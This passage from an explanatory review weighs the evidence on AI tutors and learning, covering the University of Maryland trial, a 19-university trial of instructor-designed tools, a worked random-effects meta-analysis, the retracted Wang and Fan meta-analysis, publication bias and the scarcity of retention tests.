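The most discouraging result comes from a randomised trial of an AI tutor that hardly anyone used. Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one that ran the fraction experiments) conducted the trial at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025 with 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates, and published it in October 2026 as *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*.

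The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same course or similar ones, then randomly gave some in each group access to a GPT-4o assistant inside the university's course website. The assistant drew its answers from materials the instructor had chosen, and students could decide whether to use it. It gave direct answers by default, but instructors could set it to guide students towards an answer instead.

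Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had access to the assistant. Across all courses, the gap was 0.29 SD and less certain (p < 0.10). Students with access also visited the course website on fewer days and participated much less in its online activities.

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, education professor Bartanen (2026) doubts that the assistant caused this, because only about 15% of the students offered it ever used it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the assistant lowered grades only by harming its users, and take-up was similar in the matched courses, the average user must have lost 0.37 / 0.15, or about 2.5 SD. A loss that size would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%, which is implausible after asking a chatbot a few questions.

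If anything lowered the grades, it must have been something other than use of the assistant. Liu and colleagues point to the wider availability of AI. For instance, an official assistant might have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT for their coursework. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. Instructors differ in how strictly they mark and how many online tasks they set, and randomly assigning thirty of them may not even out those differences. If a few who set little online work happened to get the assistant, their students would have taken less part in online activities even if the assistant had no effect.

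The final grade is also a poor measure of unaided learning. It usually combines exams with homework and participation, in proportions the instructor chooses. Students in either group could have used an open chatbot to raise their homework grades without learning more. A student who hands in fewer assignments can lose marks while knowing just as much. A lower grade might mean that students learned less, did less of the graded work or had a stricter marker.

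The assistant also did little tutoring. At the end of the term, only two instructors had it set to guide students instead of answering them. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% concerned practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% asked for comments on the student's own work. The trial is a reason for caution about simply adding a chatbot to a course website, but its estimate of the harm is not a credible measure of the effect of tutoring. A smaller trial in an introductory marketing course, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, found no significant difference in performance, and students who used the tutor more did no better.

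### Instructors who designed their own tools

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain on supervised exams in a much larger trial, with 42 instructors of applied science and mathematics courses and their 7,200 students. Each instructor proposed an AI tool for their own course that went beyond permitting ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce their tool immediately or wait at least a term.

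Some of the instructors built coaches that asked questions before helping, or tutors that set practice problems for the exam. Others had students interview simulated managers or run simulated businesses. Most made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer.

The analysis compares each class with the same instructor's earlier classes in the same course. If exam averages rose from 70 to 74 in classes with the new tools and from 70 to 71 in classes without them, the estimated effect would be 3 points. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between instructors, which were the main weakness of the Maryland trial. The estimated gain was 0.32 SD at the student level, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59, and 0.26 SD when each class counted equally. Attendance, online activity and course ratings did not change detectably.

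Li and colleagues counted only supervised exams taken in person, and dropped ten sets of class results because students could have used AI during the assessment. This is the right rule for measuring learning, but they had not planned it in advance. They credit the gain to instructors designing the tools themselves, but the trial cannot confirm that because every tool was designed by the instructor whose class used it. The instructors had volunteered, received technical help throughout, and knew which of their classes had the tool. Any instructor who spends months rethinking a course might teach it better. A comparison group of instructors who redesigned their courses without AI would show how much the language models mattered.

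Take-up was uneven here as well, with one instructor recalling that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once". If that was typical, regular users must have gained far more than 0.32 SD, unless most of the benefit came from activities that whole classes did together. The simulations and role plays were often done this way, but the trial was too small to compare types of tool.

### Which students gain

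The table sets out who decided when students used the AI and who gained or lost most.

| Trial | Who decided on use | Average effect | Largest gains or losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers, in lessons | 0.26 SD | Gains for stronger pupils and grade 8 |
| Nigeria | Teachers, after school | 0.24 SD | Gains for girls and stronger pupils |
| Tennessee | Pupils, during set practice | 0.06 SD | No clear difference |
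| Maryland | Students | −0.37 SD | Losses for first-generation students |
| 19 universities | Instructors and students | 0.32 SD | Not reported |

In Sierra Leone, the estimated gain was 0.25 SD for a pupil who started with an average score, 0.45 SD for one who started 1 SD above it, and only 0.06 SD for one who started 1 SD below. Gemini therefore widened the gap between stronger and weaker pupils. The split by grade was even sharper, with grade 8 classes gaining 0.35 SD from Gemini and grade 7 classes losing 0.08 SD. The grade 7 figure is based on 16 classes, too few to establish a loss, but it makes a large gain for the younger pupils look unlikely. Both grades took the same test, so the older pupils' greater knowledge of mathematics may explain both patterns.

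Google and Fab AI suspect that weaker pupils lacked motivation, digital skills or the reading ability to follow a written conversation. The results give little support to the reading explanation, since pupils who read better at the start did not gain more. However, most pupils read English poorly, so the trial had few good readers for comparison. Sharing a device could also have played a part, because the stronger pupil in a pair can do most of the thinking whoever is typing. The researchers could not check this because they could not match conversations to individual pupils.

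Nearly all the pupils in the Tennessee trial were behind in mathematics, so the trial cannot show whether pupils who were ahead would have asked Khanmigo better questions. Gains did not differ clearly by starting score, grade or background, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate differences.

At Maryland, the estimated loss for students whose parents had not been to college was more than twice that for other students. This estimate is as doubtful as the average, because so few students used the assistant. Students with the lowest high-school grades were generally the most likely to open it, contrary to the usual expectation that the best students make most use of optional help. Offering help on a course website can evidently reach students who need it, but most of them asked the assistant for information or solutions.

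## What the pooled studies show

Estimates of the effect of language models in whole-class trials range from a loss of 0.37 SD to a gain of 0.32 SD. A meta-analysis combines conflicting results like these by taking a weighted average of the effects in many studies. The average can be more precise than any single trial, but it depends on which studies it includes and what each one measured.

### How a meta-analysis weights its studies

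Chance affects a large trial less than a small one, so the large trial should count for more. The standard error of a result measures how far chance is likely to have moved it, and the square of the standard error is the variance. If every trial were estimating the same true effect, the best weight for each would be one divided by its variance.

Trials of language models use different students, tools and tests, so their true effects probably differ too. A random-effects meta-analysis allows for this by adding the variance between studies, written τ²:

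weight = 1 / (the study's own variance + τ²)

Contractor and Reyes publish the standard error for the Middlebury trial. The standard error for the Sierra Leone lessons can be calculated from the published interval, and the one for the Trio programming experiment from the published p-value.

| Trial | Effect (SD) | Standard error | Variance | Share of weight without τ² | Share of weight with τ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
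| Sierra Leone | 0.26 | 0.117 | 0.014 | 48% | 38% |
| Middlebury, first test | 0.28 | 0.123 | 0.015 | 44% | 38% |
| Trio | −0.74 | 0.287 | 0.082 | 8% | 24% |

Without τ², the weights are 1/0.014 = 71, 1/0.015 = 67 and 1/0.082 = 12, and the weighted average is 0.19 SD. The estimate of τ² starts with each trial's squared distance from 0.19, multiplied by the trial's weight. These products are 0.4, 0.6 and 10.5, or about 11.4 in all. If the trials shared one true effect, chance would produce a total of about 2, one less than the number of trials. The excess of 9.4 is a sign that the true effects differ. Dividing it by 86, which is 150 − (71² + 67² + 12²)/150, where 150 is the sum of the weights, gives τ² = 0.11.

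Adding τ² (0.11) to each trial's variance changes the weights to 8.1, 8.0 and 5.2. The average falls to 0.02 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.40 to 0.45. Because τ² is larger than any of the three variances, the smallest trial has three times its earlier share of the weight.

The average of 0.02 SD combines two trials that found clear gains with the Trio trial, which found a large loss among working programmers under time pressure, so it describes none of them. Including only studies of students would exclude the Trio trial and raise the average to 0.27 SD, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.44. The choice of studies can therefore affect the result more than the method of averaging does.

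### The retracted average

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published *The effect of ChatGPT on students' learning performance, learning perception, and higher-order thinking* in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*. They pooled 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.867 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 81st percentile. They recommended using it widely at various grade levels. According to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026), readers opened the article 492,000 times and other publications cited it 270 times.

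Six days after Wang and Fan (2025) was published, František Bartoš and colleagues posted a reanalysis of the same data that pointed to substantial publication bias, according to *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026). In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, other researchers reported numerous errors in the data that Wang and Fan had taken from the studies. Two weeks of correspondence with the pair had not resolved the problems, and the researchers urged the editors to consider a retraction. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) found that the 51 articles included one duplicate, one that a journal had retracted, one with no comparison group and one that was itself a meta-analysis.

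The journal retracted the article on 22 April 2026. According to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026), the editor cited "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" and wrote that these undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. Wang and Fan had not responded to correspondence about the retraction. The notice does not specify the discrepancies, so it does not show which of the critics' points the editor accepted.

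Other pooled estimates have similar weaknesses. Strohmaier and colleagues report that Patrick O'Neill audited 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education and found serious problems in every one. None of the 14 had adequately checked for publication bias, according to *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, published by Code Acts in Education.

### Unmatched groups and aided tests

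Even an accurate average of these studies would be hard to interpret. Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, argue that an effect means little unless researchers describe exactly how students used ChatGPT, describe what the control group did, and use a test that measures learning. They checked some of the studies in another meta-analysis, by Deng and colleagues, that reported a gain of 0.70 SD, and found that only a small minority met all three conditions.

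Lawson and colleagues then checked the studies behind both meta-analyses. For each comparison, they asked whether the two groups had the same general kind of teaching and help, the same practice for the test and the same study time. They did not count ChatGPT's own features, such as personalised replies, as a mismatch. In one matched comparison, some students discussed image processing with ChatGPT and others with a trained teacher.

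| | Deng and colleagues | Wang and Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons checked | 63 | 46 |
| Clearly matched on all three points | 6 (10%) | 3 (7%) |
| Matched if unclear cases get the benefit of the doubt | 43 (68%) | 29 (63%) |
| Measured learning directly, without ChatGPT | 41 (65%) | 28 (61%) |

The range between the second and third rows is wide because many articles described the control group's teaching as "traditional" and gave little other detail. Where the teaching methods clearly differed, the difference almost always favoured the ChatGPT group, for example because only that group got feedback. ChatGPT users learned significantly more in 27 of the comparisons in Deng and colleagues' set, but only one of those 27 was clearly matched. An unmatched comparison can still show that feedback from ChatGPT is better than no feedback, but not that it is better than an answer sheet.

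A more basic problem is that students in some of the studies could use ChatGPT on the test, so their scores measure assisted performance. This happened in seven of the comparisons from Deng and colleagues and eight from Wang and Fan. In one, the ChatGPT group translated a text with ChatGPT while the control group translated it by hand.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of people learning to program and found an average gain of 0.14 SD, which was not significant. The average was −0.06 SD in the studies that banned AI from the final test and 0.76 SD in the three that allowed it. Whether students had AI during the test accounted for about 45% of the variation between studies, while the programming language, course length and students' level of education accounted for none. The last three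 comparisons rest on very few studies, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

Who designed the test also matters. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* coded the outcomes in two large meta-analyses, one on chatbots and one on ChatGPT. Only 12% of the studies used standardised achievement tests, and 10% used real outcomes such as course grades. If Kraft's ratio held here, with effects two to four times as large on narrow tests as on broad ones, a gain of 0.8 SD on researchers' own tests would correspond to a gain of 0.2 to 0.4 SD on a broad test.

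Better statistics don't solve these problems. Fan, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, used a three-level model to pool 36 studies with 7,229 participants. (Changxin Fan, the lead author, is not the Fan of the retracted article.) The studies reported 132 effects, nearly four each. Results from the same students are not independent, so the model separates chance variation in each result, variation among results within a study, and variation between studies.

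Fan and colleagues found an average effect of 0.50 SD, but this figure combines learning with attitudes. Gains in motivation, self-confidence and similar outcomes averaged 0.45 SD. Gains in knowledge and skills, mostly measured by tests and marks, averaged 0.36 SD, the lowest of the four categories with enough data. They also included studies without random assignment and outcomes that students rated themselves, so 0.36 SD is probably too high an estimate of unaided learning.

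### Fourteen trials with unaided tests

Contractor and Reyes used much stricter rules to choose trials for comparison with their own result. A trial had to recruit students, include at least 50 people, assign them at random, and test them without AI. It also needed a control group with no AI. They excluded trials that compared AI only with another form of help, such as human tutoring or written hints. Each trial also had to report an effect that they could express in standard deviations, with a standard error or interval.

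Fourteen studies met all seven rules. Contractor and Reyes left their own experiment out of the pool. They first combined the results within each study, so that a study with three results did not count three times. The random-effects average was 0.19 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29.

| Students and subject | Number of students | Effects on unaided tests (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Sierra Leone | 1,423 | 0.26 |
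| Mathematics, Turkey | 839 | −0.19, −0.01 |
| English, Nigeria | 759 | 0.24, 0.21 |
| Esperanto, Nottingham | 572 | 0.04, −0.12 |
| Physics, China | 349 | 0.21, 0.03, 0.11 |
| Economics, Berlin | 334 | 0.34, 0.13 |
| Java programming, Munich | 275 | −0.07, −0.01 |
| Dental skills, Wuhan University | 187 | 0.67 |
| Python programming, Germany | 176 | 0.25, 0.42 |
| Orthopaedics, Jinan University | 110 | 0.40 |
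| Construction engineering | 95 | 0.86, 0.09 |
| Children's heart disease, Sun Yat-sen University | 77 | −0.07 |
| Radiation biology, Cyprus | 70 | 0.52 |
| Python programming, ages 10 to 17 | 69 | −0.05, 0.41 |

The interval from 0.08 to 0.29 describes the uncertainty in the average, and the range of effects a school should expect is much wider. Contractor and Reyes do not report the between-study variance (τ²), but variances estimated from the sample sizes put the standard deviation between studies at roughly 0.17. On that estimate, the true effect in another similar trial would usually lie between about −0.15 and 0.55 SD.

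The trials also tested very different uses of language models, from open chatbots that students used on their own to sessions that teachers ran. An average across all of them therefore does not measure the effect of any one use.

The rules exclude large effects in both directions. Limiting the pool to students leaves out the large loss among the Trio programmers, as well as the patent lawyers and the adults recruited online. Requiring a control group that had neither AI nor another special form of help leaves out the large gain in the Harvard physics trial and the comparison of LearnLM with human tutors.

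These exclusions make the average easier to interpret, but they also mean it provides little evidence about learning at work or about students who would otherwise use an open chatbot.

### Small samples and missing results

Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. Small trials make the bias worse because chance affects their results more. The researcher Ilkka Tuomi pointed out that fewer than 35 students used ChatGPT in 33 of the studies that Wang and Fan pooled. With 35 students in each group, a gain has to reach about 0.48 SD to be statistically significant. If the true gain were 0.2 SD and journals published only significant gains, every published estimate from trials of that size would be more than twice the true gain.

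A random-effects average is especially vulnerable to publication bias because τ² gives small studies extra weight. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues tried to correct for this bias across 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses, which covered older educational software as well as language models. They found strong evidence that the bias was severe. Correcting for it cut the average to 0.196 SD, about a third of its original size, with an interval from 0 to 0.323. A new study could plausibly find anything from a loss of 1.5 SD to a gain of 1.9 SD, too wide a range for the average to predict what will happen in one classroom.

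Other teams have found no sign of publication bias. Strohmaier and colleagues run a living meta-analysis of mathematics learning, searching for new studies and publishing a revised estimate every two months. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies and puts the gain at 0.52 SD, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.72. They exclude studies with implausible data or references to nonexistent articles unless the authors can explain them. Maier and colleagues also found no sign of publication bias in their ten programming studies. However, tests for missing studies work poorly when there are few studies or when the effects vary a great deal for other reasons, and both are true of those ten.

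Nearly half of the 37 mathematics studies did not assign students at random, and the 12 trials that randomised individual students found an average effect of only 0.35 SD. The average effect also depended heavily on the teacher's role. It was 0.68 SD when both groups had a teacher and one also used AI, 0.21 SD when neither group had a teacher, and 0.09 SD when AI replaced the teacher. Unmatched comparisons are most likely in the first case, because the AI group may get more help than the control group.

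In the stricter pool of 14 trials, smaller studies found larger effects, which is a common sign of publication bias. The simple average is 0.36 SD for the seven studies with fewer than 200 students and 0.09 SD for the seven larger ones. Small trials that found no effect may not have been published. Another explanation is that four of the seven small trials involved medical or dental students, who may have gained more for reasons unrelated to trial size. Fourteen studies are too few to separate these explanations, but the gap is a reason to treat 0.19 SD as closer to the top of the plausible range for ordinary use than to the bottom.

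### Novelty and older models

Students may work harder for a few weeks because a tool is new, which would inflate the results of short trials. If this were the main source of the gains, they should shrink as students spend more time with the tool. In mathematics, Strohmaier and colleagues found the reverse. The estimated gain was 0.39 SD after one hour of use and rose by 0.14 SD with each doubling, so eight hours would give about 0.81 SD. This is only weak evidence against a pure novelty effect, because longer programmes often differ in other ways, such as having a teacher who plans the lessons. Total hours of use also differ from calendar time, and a tool that students use once a week can stay new for a long time.

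Nearly all the pooled trials used models that companies have since replaced. Fan and colleagues, who ended their search in July 2025, grouped the models into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found no significant difference between the two. Strohmaier and colleagues grouped the mathematics studies by model year and found an average effect of 0.42 SD for models from 2022 and 0.74 SD for those from 2025, but the intervals overlap widely and the evidence for any trend is weak.

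Newer models explain better, but they also make it easier for students to delegate their work. The pooled studies cannot show which change matters more because few of them recorded how students used the model.

### Transfer and lasting learning

A meta-analysis can only combine what researchers have measured, and few have measured lasting learning. Of the 14 trials in the stricter pool, only the one with children learning Python included a separate retention test, a week after the lessons. Adak and colleagues found just one study of transfer or delayed retention among the 88 they coded. Only 34 of the studies measured any later result, such as whether the learner completed the task, and just nine combined an estimate of what the learner knew, help chosen using that estimate, an explicit teaching strategy and a measured result.

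Adak and colleagues still conclude that tutors built on language models can improve learning, depending on how the teaching is structured and how much effort the learner makes. In mathematics, three of the 37 studies included a delayed test. Gains averaged 0.72 SD on those tests and 0.51 SD on immediate tests, but with only three studies, the true average for delayed tests could be anywhere from 0.22 to 1.22 SD.
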